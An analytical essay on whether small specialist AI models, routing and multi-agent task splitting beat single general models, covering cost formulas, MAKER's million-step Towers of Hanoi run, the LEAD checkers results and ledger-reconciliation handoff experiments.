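Microsoft now builds small models for single fields. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft AI, lists models for programming, spreadsheets, images, speech and transcription, and reports that they cut processor costs by 50–90% in many cases. Microsoft made the spreadsheet model by training a small programming model further inside Excel. Suleyman compares its performance to GPT-5.6's, but only on the most common tasks.

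The best documented of these models, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, looks for security flaws in software. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), it has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheap to run. It works inside MDASH, a system in which more than 100 agents use several models to find, confirm and repair flaws.

Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, announced in July that the system had scored 96% on CyberGym, 12 percentage points above Anthropic's Mythos. CyberGym has more than 1,500 tasks based on real software projects, and a system has to produce inputs that trigger flaws in them. In August Suleyman and Gallot removed the 12-point claim and explained that there were three ways to count:

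| What counts as a success | MDASH's score |
|---|--:|
| An input crashes the program through any flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several inputs triggers a known flaw | 90.4% |
| The single input that the system chooses triggers a known flaw | 86.3% |

The last figure, which also leaves out some doubtful crashes, is the one on the public leaderboard. It still puts MDASH ahead of Mythos.

None of these scores comes from the small model alone, because MDASH sends the hardest 10% of tasks to GPT-5.4, a general model. When Microsoft ran the specialist by itself with simple tools, the model solved no tasks on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to write working attacks. Microsoft had trained it not to help attackers, so refusals may partly explain the score of zero.

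A before-and-after comparison shows more clearly what the specialist adds. When Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with it, the CyberGym score rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. The cost fell by half compared with Microsoft's previous combination of OpenAI models, not with Mythos. This is good evidence that a specialist can make a system both better and cheaper, although Microsoft ran the test itself and had designed the model and MDASH to work together.

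Suleyman also wants every model in a product to be replaceable, in case a supplier withdraws one. Microsoft therefore keeps the tools and memory outside the models, so that each model is a replaceable module, like a processor in System/360.

### Judgement that isn't on the internet

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* considered whether specialised models could threaten the big AI companies, using a hedge fund and a legal model as examples. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the article, *Small but mighty* (2026), models built for a whole profession tend to fall behind the next general model, but training a model on one firm's own work may give a more lasting advantage.

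Investors at the hedge fund, Bridgewater, constantly have to decide which documents are worth reading. They would skip an article about President Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about share prices falling after a tariff threat, and they find it hard to explain the difference.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a test on six tasks of this sort. General models averaged about 50% with only a plain description of each task, and in the mid-70s with better instructions written by experts. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT-5.5, scored 78.2%. Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on examples of the investors' decisions. It scored 84.7%, making about 30% fewer errors than the best general model, and cost 13.8 times less to run.

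Getting correct examples was much of the work. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. It trained a model on them anyway, had the model relabel the same documents, and asked its investors to settle only the cases where the model's label differed from the original.

The trained model had learned from the investors' decisions, while the general models had only instructions. So the result shows that the examples helped, but not that a smaller model makes better use of them than a large one would. The Decoder also points out that both companies have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines Lab sells the training service that Bridgewater used.

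Secret data may not be necessary. In August Bridgewater reported that another open model, trained on verified examples of database queries, had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 at writing such queries. It concluded that mistakes in the standard training data had been the main obstacle. But competitors can correct those mistakes too, so this advantage may not last as long as one based on decisions that only Bridgewater's investors have made.

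The legal example isn't about one firm's work. Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for others, worked with the legal AI company Harvey on a public set of legal tasks. A task counts as passed only if the answer meets every criterion that experts set for it. These are the results for 100 tasks:

| System | Tasks passed | Running cost | Cost per pass |
|---|--:|--:|--:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 | $68 |
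| Kimi K2.6, an open model | 11 | $75 | $7 |
| Kimi K2.6 with legal training | 15 | $84 | $6 |
| GLM 5.1, an open model | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM 5.1, free to consult Opus | 18 | $368 | $20 |

The trained Kimi did about as well as Opus at an eleventh of the running cost. But Kimi was cheap before the legal training, so the saving came from choosing a cheaper general model, not from specialising. The training added four passes, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

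Harvey later came closer to tuning a model to one firm. It helped train a model with 27 billion parameters on a synthetic set of a law firm's past cases, so that the model didn't have to search all of them for every question. This cut the cost per query by 90% while keeping the results competitive with leading general models. It is not yet clear how well the method works on a real firm's files.

A real firm would also have to trust whoever trains its models. In autumn 2026 Fireworks disclosed two security breaches that exposed data from customers including Uber and Notion, according to Inc. Russia.

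### What routing costs

Some tasks are easy to route because even a simple router can recognise them, as it can a chess position. Chess is the main example in *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an article republished by O'Reilly. Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer, is widely considered much stronger than any human, while ChatGPT became known for making illegal moves.

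Rosenblat also trained a tiny 15-million-parameter language model on a home computer. It correctly predicted 27% of human players' next moves. The experiment shows how easily one person can build a specialist model, but a model that predicts human moves won't necessarily find good ones. Stockfish is strong because it uses a search method designed for chess, so its success supports the case for specialised tools more than the case for small language models.

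With most office work, it is hard to know in advance whether a specialist can do a task. One solution is to let the specialist try first and pass its failures to a general model. Let the specialist cost *c* per task and solve a share *p*, let the general model cost *g*, and let *d* be the share of the specialist's failures that somebody detects. The average cost per task is

*C* = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *g*

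and the share of tasks that fail unnoticed is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

If the specialist costs 1 unit per task and solves 65% of tasks, and the general model costs 10, then trying the specialist first and sending every failure to the general model costs an average of 1 + 0.35 × 10 = 4.5 units per task. That is less than half the cost of using the general model for everything. If only 80% of failures are detected, the average falls to 3.8 units, but only because the undetected failures, 7% of all tasks, are never sent to the general model.

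The last column of this table adds a loss of 50 units for every unnoticed failure. For simplicity, it assumes that the general model solves everything it receives:

| Failures detected | Running cost | Unnoticed failures | Cost including losses |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 100% | 4.5 | 0% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 7% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 17.5% | 11.5 |

If 50% of failures are detected, routing has the lowest running cost but costs more overall than giving every task to the general model for 10 units. If 80% are detected, the general model is the better choice once an unnoticed failure costs more than about 89 units.

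Detecting errors also adds to the cost. If checking each of the specialist's answers costs 3 units, the total with perfect detection rises from 4.5 to 7.5. A router that recognised hard tasks beforehand would avoid the wasted first attempts, but this would save only 0.35 units per task. Most of the potential savings depend on whether the check is cheap and reliable.

Security testing is well suited to routing because running a program shows whether an input crashes it, much as Simon's burglar hears a click when a dial is right. Legal work has no such signal. The trained Kimi met about 88% of the individual criteria but passed only 15% of tasks, so most of the documents that failed were nearly right, and a busy lawyer could easily miss their errors.

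Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, describes savings on a banking test from adapting the instructions to each model and, in one version, sending difficult situations to a larger model. The method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, and the figures exclude developers' time.

### How long a specialist has to pay for itself

Training costs money before it saves any. Let *F* be the cost of training, *s* the saving per task, *N* the number of tasks a month and *T* the number of months until a new general model removes the advantage. Training pays if

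*N* × *T* × *s* > *F*

Let one unit in the routing example be one cent, and let training cost $500,000. With perfect detection the specialist saves 5.5 cents per task. If the general model's price halves to 5 cents, the saving shrinks to 2.25 cents. The company then recovers the cost of training after this many months:

| Tasks a month | General model costs 10 cents | General model costs 5 cents |
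|--:|--:|--:|
| 100,000 | 91 | 222 |
| 1 million | 9 | 22 |
| 10 million | 0.9 | 2.2 |

A company with a million tasks a month would benefit from training a specialist model if it stayed useful for a year, but not if the price of general models halved soon after training. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) describes a price war among AI companies, so such a price drop is a realistic risk.

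The specialist also has to compete with cheap general models. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse* gives September 2026 prices of $50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark. Suppose a cheap general model costs 1 cent per task, like the specialist, but solves 55% of the tasks instead of 65%. Sending its failures to the expensive model brings the average cost to 5.5 cents per task, one cent more than with the specialist. At a million tasks a month, the specialist would then need 50 months to pay for itself.

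Few specialist models are sure to keep their advantage for 50 months. On CyberGym, the best single model scored 17.9% in June 2025, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, and Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. Progress was slower on Bridgewater's tasks, where GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 but was only marginally more accurate. This fits the *Financial Times*'s suggestion that private judgement gives a longer advantage, though a comparison of two versions of one model is weak evidence.

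Repeating the training on a better base model is expensive. By August 2026 Harvey had moved from Kimi K2.6 to its successor, Kimi K3, and trained it for two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 processors. That is roughly 220,000 processor-hours, or $1.1 million at an assumed $5 an hour, excluding the experts' pay. The result, Tenet, completed nearly twice as many legal tasks as Kimi K3 without this training. It cost slightly more to run, at $5.92 per task compared with $5.62, according to Fireworks.

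Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters began with light fine-tuning, a cheaper form of training, which improved the tasks it was aimed at but made the models worse at others. The company then switched to longer, more ambitious training.

### Which model should be in charge

Routing whole tasks is the simplest arrangement, but an orchestrator can also divide one task among several small models. The question is then where ability matters most. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters each. The orchestrator planned the work and assigned parts of it to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, which could not communicate with one another. They compared this team with a single Qwen3 model that had 32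 billion parameters and direct access to the tools. Both the orchestrator and the single model could reason before acting.

| Test | Team of 8B models | Single 32B model |
|---|--:|--:|
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | 14.0% | 15.0% |
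| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team was about four times as fast as the larger model, but clearly beat it only in mathematics, where it solved 33 of 60 problems (55%) instead of 27 (45%). The helpers don't explain that gain, because the orchestrator solved the mathematics problems without calling them. It did rely on a shared record of earlier steps, and its score fell to 36.7% without that record.

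Letting the orchestrator reason raised the team's score on the research tasks from 12.7% to 23.0%, while letting only the helpers reason raised it to 15.8%. Once the orchestrator could reason, the team scored about the same with helpers of 1.7 billion parameters (23.0%) as with helpers of 32 billion (23.6%). Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's ability limits such teams. That ability depends on more than size, since letting the small orchestrator reason improved results more than using a larger one.

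This supports Ngo's view that whoever combines the services needs the broader understanding. But the helpers were the same general model with different tools, so the study doesn't test models trained as specialists. The models are also weak by late-2026 standards.

Fireworks had success with the opposite arrangement, in which the cheaper model, GLM 5.1, did the legal work and chose when to call Opus for advice. It made an average of 0.83 calls per task and passed 18 tasks, compared with 12 without advice. This arrangement also faces the detection problem, because it only works if the cheaper model can detect when it needs help.

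### What is left for specialist firms

Firms that sell AI for one field, such as accounting or law, usually sell a complete program in which customers do their work. A general agent can now do some of that work itself and call outside services for the rest. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, ask whether such firms should replace their programs with services that agents can call.

The argument starts from Coase's work on transaction costs. Customers used to buy whole programs because combining parts from different suppliers cost too much. An agent can combine the parts cheaply, so customers have less reason to buy the whole program, but they will still pay for whatever the agent can't easily assemble.

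Hydari and Muzaffar think the answer depends on how easy a result is to check and who has to answer for it. Extracting figures from invoices is easy to check, so a firm can sell it as a bounded service. An audit opinion needs evidence, review and a licensed accountant's signature, so a firm that supports audits should let agents start the work but keep control of the records and the approval process. Many firms do both kinds of work. In law, for example, an agent can call a service that checks citations, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the court brief.

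A firm that becomes only a service also depends on the company that owns the agent. That company can send customers to a competitor or build the same function itself, even if the technical standards for connecting services are open. Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialist firms to work with several agents.

Customers also take on what Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt. A council that tells an agent to approve invoices below £500 has in effect set a policy. If the limit changes to £300, someone has to find every prompt that contains the old limit. A specialist program would keep such rules in one place, where staff can test them and see who changed them.

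The argument is plausible, but Hydari and Muzaffar don't measure how much customers will pay for accountability. The specialist firm often isn't the one accountable for mistakes. In their example of software that predicts machine failures, the company that operates the machines is responsible, and the AI firm supplies evidence. An agent's owner could also learn to keep good records. Hydari and Muzaffar accept that the boundary can move, as it did when courts and law firms began to rely on software to sort large numbers of legal documents.

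## A million-step puzzle split into single steps

The small teams that Żywot and colleagues built needed an able orchestrator to work out how to divide each task. If people work out the division beforehand, an ordinary program can hand out the parts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task about as finely as possible. Their system, MAKER, gave each move of a puzzle with more than a million moves to a separate call to a language model, and finished the puzzle without a wrong move.

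### Twenty disks

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can go to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle one. A player with *D* disks therefore has to move *D* − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the *D* − 1 disks on top of it. If *M*(*D*) is the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle,

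*M*(*D*) = 2 × *M*(*D* − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. In general, *D* disks take 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. By the multiplication rule, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle without an error, and practically no chance of doing so with twenty disks.

Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that leading models almost always failed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than a handful of disks when they wrote out all the moves in one answer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that the models could still reason, because their accuracy in listing the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle fell as it would if small random errors were adding up. Newer models also do better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of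 the Hanoi puzzles in the test without help.

### One call per move

Each call in MAKER receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy has two parts:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that involves another disk.

With two disks, the small one moves to the middle peg, the large one moves to the third peg, and then the small one moves on top of the large one. Each call returns a move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call.

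The program sends the model the same question several times and counts identical answers. It accepts the first answer to get *k* votes ahead of every other. The vote covers both the move and the new position, so it also checks the information that goes to the next call.

Before counting answers, the program discards any that are too long or in the wrong format, and asks again. One format check is that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

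### How large a lead is enough

Suppose a single call is right with probability *p*, and that every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping all the right and wrong votes produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. This is true of every such pair, so the chance that the wrong answer wins is

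1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*) ≈ ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*

If calls are right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, this is about (0.01/0.99)^*k*:

| Lead | Chance that a wrong move wins | Wrong moves expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of finishing without one | Average votes per move |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | about 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
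| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

With a required lead of 3 votes, the task would probably fail. Raising the lead to 4 costs a third more and makes success almost certain. Each additional vote makes it feasible to complete a task about 99 times as long, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on longer parts is harder because two answers agree only if all their moves match. With *p* = 0.99 and a 95% chance of finishing, Meyerson and colleagues' formula for total cost implies that ten moves per call would cost about 10% more than one, a hundred would cost twice as much as one, and a thousand about 17,000 times as much. So the parts have to be short, but they can be longer than a single move. The formula also leaves out the cost of processing the instructions again in every call, which is higher when the parts are very short.

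### The models and the result

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of moves, without discarding faulty answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives these projected costs for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Model | Errors per move | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|--:|--:|--:|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
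| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen3 | 23.4% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

A ninth model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, got every move wrong, so voting couldn't help it. Among the other models, size was a poor predictor of accuracy. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, made slightly more errors than gpt-oss-20B, which has 20 billion. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because OpenAI's service was more dependable.

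At an error rate of 0.22%, about 2,300 moves would have gone wrong without voting. When an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the formula gives a 99% chance of no errors, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. The program settled the vast majority after three votes, but one move took 18. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and on this move the model often read one list from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2. The wrong votes split between two versions of the new position, and the right answer eventually gained the three-vote lead.

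Every call went to the same general model with almost the same instructions, so the experiment is evidence for splitting and checking work, not for training specialists. A short computer program would be a more sensible way to solve this particular puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and use the puzzle to test whether a model can follow a plan for a very long time.

### Why this puzzle splits so well

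The complete position consists of twenty numbers in three lists. Together with the previous move and the strategy, it determines the next move, so nothing else from the history matters. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* shows how much depends on this. If each handoff causes a failure with probability *h*, the chance of completing *L* steps can't exceed

e^(−(*L* − 1)*h*)

however good the voting is. For twenty disks, one failure in a million handoffs limits the chance of success to 35%, and one in 10 million limits it to 90%. The notes of the interviewer in the bus report, which left out the steep hill, would be nowhere near reliable enough.

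Each move also has one right answer in a fixed form, so a program can count votes without judging the answers. Two good drafts of a bus recommendation, by contrast, would rarely match word for word. Because the right moves are known in advance, the researchers could measure the error rate before they paid for the full run.

People had already done the hardest part by supplying the strategy and deciding what counted as a step. The projected cost leaves out that work, just as Simon's parable leaves out the time Hora spent designing stable subassemblies.

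### When the votes share an error

Repeating a question removes an error only if the model doesn't keep making it. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of 4 votes, but one error in 10,000 is one that every call repeats on that move. This adds, on average, one failure per million moves and lowers the chance of finishing from 99% to about 35%. Requiring a larger lead does not prevent these errors.

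Voting reduces accuracy on a move where one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of 3 only 23% of the time. If the vote requires a lead of 10, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time.

Even in the Hanoi run, votes shared some errors. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two the researchers expected. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors.

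Shared errors are much more common in other kinds of work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

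*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that *N* attempts are worth if their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Having each attempt use a different strategy, the obvious remedy, didn't work on the competition mathematics in the study.

### A puzzle with 195 moves

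The most direct criticism of MAKER comes from Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*. They tested single-step calls on Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 checkers of each colour. As in the Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy. These are the success rates of the model o4-mini:

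| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single steps | Single steps with voting | LEAD |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The model made hardly any errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board, leaving one checker out of a long row of identical ones. Hanoi disks have different numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé think numbering the checkers might help, but they didn't test it.

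Their version of voting also lacked MAKER's format checks. A board with a missing checker is too short, so a check like the one that counted the disks would have caught many of these errors, though not those that leave the format intact. The result is therefore stronger evidence against voting alone than against MAKER as a whole.

LEAD, their alternative, first samples several single-step answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and LEAD compares the predictions for the disputed move. For 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for single-step voting.

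A model can predict a move much more accurately if it starts earlier in the sequence. On GPT-5.2's hardest move in a larger version of the puzzle, its predictions were right 50% of the time when it started with that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Splitting the task into single moves had removed context that the model could use.

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models tend to fail on different moves, so a vote among several models might do better on this puzzle. In contrast, models tended to get the same Colombian law questions wrong, perhaps because they had learned the same misconceptions, whereas copying errors differ from model to model.

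### Tasks without a ready-made split

*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement by Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, names planning and generating ideas as the next things to split. Meyerson and colleagues had already made a start with multiplication. Agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, other agents voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But there are well-known ways to split a multiplication problem into parts, and anyone can check the answer.

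Office work is a harder test. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the AI company Lyzr in which a planner splits tasks such as matching invoices, and models from several companies vote on each step. They report that splitting alone left the error rate at 5% per step, while voting with up to 13 agents reduced it to 3.4 errors per million. But they also estimate the correlation between different companies' models at 0.08, and with that value their formula for correlated errors gives about 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million.

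Models also seem to need help choosing how to split a task. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gave models tools for dividing long documents among copies of themselves, and found that untrained models generally used the tools badly. Trial and error during training wasn't enough to fix this on a modest computing budget, so the paper used worked examples to teach the models set patterns. For tasks such as counting, where order doesn't matter, the copies work separately and the system merges their results in stages. Where order matters, each copy passes a running record to the next, much as MAKER passes on the position of the disks.

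## Ledger reconciliation: one AI agent or several

To reconcile a ledger, a bookkeeper goes through the transactions in order and works out the balance after each one. An AI agent can do this too, but everything it reads stays in its context, and many models make more mistakes as their context fills. If a new agent takes over every few transactions, its context stays short, but its only record of the earlier work is the previous agent's summary.

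Akshit Anchan and Nayonika Sen use this task in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* to explain why studies of AI teams contradict one another. Some researchers have proved that a single agent should always do at least as well as a team, while others have proved that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. Anchan and Sen argue that much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions, especially about how quickly errors increase as the context fills and how much each handoff loses.

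### Errors in a long context

The evidence that long contexts cause errors is broad but uneven. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with a short one. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 99.3% to 69.7%. Kelly Hong and colleagues found declines in 18 models, though the size of the decline varied by task. Yufeng Du and colleagues found that accuracy falls even when the model finds the relevant passage.

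Anchan and Sen ran their own small test with the open model gpt-oss-20b. They gave it the same 100 arithmetic problems, two attempts each, with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant padding in front. The model got 5.5% of the sums wrong with no padding and 6% with the most. The instructions at the top also asked for the answer on a final line in a set format. The model always included that line when there was no padding, but omitted it 25.5% of the time with the most. In 47 of those 51 responses the number was still right, but a program that reads only the final line would have rejected them all. The measured effect of a long context therefore depends on whether a missing final line counts as an error.

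### When a fresh agent pays off

Let *c* be the number of tokens in an agent's context and ε(*c*) the chance that it gets the next transaction wrong. Anchan and Sen measure errors by the log-loss

*g*(*c*) = −ln(1 − ε(*c*))

For small chances of failure, this is almost the same number, so a 1% chance of failure has a log-loss of about 0.01. Log-losses are useful because they add when chances of success multiply. If the log-losses of all the steps add up to *G*, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−*G*). Like the multiplication rule, this assumes that steps fail independently.

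For illustration, Anchan and Sen suppose that the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They set *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c* and let each handoff add *h* = 0.02, about as much damage as a 2% chance of failure. They chose plausible values and did not measure them.

A single agent has 1,000 + 400*t* tokens in its context at transaction *t*. Its chance of an error is about 1% at the first transaction, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th. For *L* transactions, its total log-loss is

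0.007*L* + 0.001*L*(*L* + 1)

Now let a new agent take over at every transaction. The first has a log-loss of 0.009. Each later one always has 1,700 tokens in its context, which gives 0.0105, and the handoff adds 0.02. The total is

0.009 + 0.0305(*L* − 1)

Subtracting the second total from the first gives (*L* − 1)(0.001*L* − 0.0215), which is positive when *L* is greater than 21.5, so splitting is better from 22 transactions onward. The single agent already does worse than a fresh one on the 12th transaction, but the team needs ten more transactions to make up for its earlier handoffs.

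A new agent at every transaction is not the best division, however. If each agent handles *m* transactions, the growing context costs about λ*km*/2 per transaction, where λ is the slope of *g* and *k* the tokens each transaction adds. The handoff costs *h*/*m* per transaction. On a long task, the sum is smallest at

*m* = √(2*h* / λ*k*)

which is about 4.5 here. With five transactions per agent, the same assumptions make splitting worthwhile from 8 transactions instead of 22:

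| Transactions | One agent succeeds | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a longer context caused no extra errors, handoffs would only do harm, and one agent would be best for tasks of any length. If errors rise with context and then level off, whether splitting helps depends on how much error a fresh agent avoids over its whole turn. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, agents that handle one step each never beat a single continuous agent, but agents that handle two steps each beat it on every task of 28 steps or more.

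### The measured ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested whether the model could predict a real result. Their ledgers started with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and holds, which set money aside. Other entries released a hold or reversed a payment from 3 to 12 transactions earlier and gave only its reference number, so the agent had to find the amount. One system used a single long conversation, while the other started a new agent every five transactions, with a note that was supposed to contain the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b.

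The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens, 29% between 20,000 and 25,000, and 71% above 36,000. The error rate rose much more steeply than in the arithmetic test, probably because each transaction depended on the earlier ones, whereas the arithmetic problems followed irrelevant text.

To measure the loss from a handoff, Anchan and Sen had the model process twelve transactions and then do the next five twice. It failed on 5.2% of steps when it continued the conversation and on 2.0% when it started from a note of about 180 tokens. The model did better with the note because its context was much shorter. After adjusting for context length, they estimated the loss from a handoff at 0.036. The 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so it is unclear from the data whether the notes lost anything.

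They calculated from these measurements that splitting would start to help at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They tested the predictions on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A run counted as a success if the agents got every transaction other than the fees right and carried the balance correctly through every note. Fees didn't count because they depend on the balance, so one early mistake makes all later fees wrong.

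| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Five-step agents: predicted | Five-step agents: observed |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team also reached the correct final balance more often than the single agent: 64% versus 49% of the time with 20 transactions, 18% versus 4% with 50, and 10% versus 0% with 100.

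All three ledger lengths are above the predicted break-even point, so the experiment confirms that splitting won where predicted, but not that one agent wins on shorter ledgers. Anchan and Sen also chose their analysis after the runs were complete, which makes the close match less impressive than if they had published the prediction beforehand. They tested only one small model, on its lowest reasoning setting. A limit of 512 tokens per step cut off 5.1% of the single agent's answers and almost none of the team's. The team still led when the affected ledgers were excluded, but only 12 of the 100-transaction ledgers remained.

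The note also suited the task unusually well, because it was meant to cover the last twelve transactions and no entry referred back further than that. The designers knew what later agents would need, just as MAKER's designers knew that later agents would need the position of the Hanoi disks. The interviewer who left out the steep hill by the hospital did not know which details would be needed later.

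The gain came from splitting the context. It did not come from specialists, because every agent was a copy of the same general AI system. It didn't strictly require several agents either, because in the model, one agent that clears its context every five transactions and continues from its own note is equivalent to a team.

### Short questions and equal budgets

The strongest evidence for a single agent comes from tasks with short contexts. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything available to a single agent, and *M* a message that another agent writes on the basis of *C*. Then

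*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than its source does. An agent with *C* could always write the message itself and proceed from there, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher.

That is a limit on what an ideal agent could achieve. To see what real ones do, Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts, such as who founded the company that made a certain product. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same total allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. These are the average scores of the single agent, a team that worked in sequence, and a team whose members criticised one another's answers:

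| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequence | Debate |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from the two Gemini models, whose thinking the researchers could only roughly control. A team makes several calls, and Gemini produced more visible reasoning for teams than for a single agent under the same nominal limit. At higher budgets, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best in most comparisons. It was clearly ahead of the team that worked in sequence, which is the closest equivalent to handing over a ledger.

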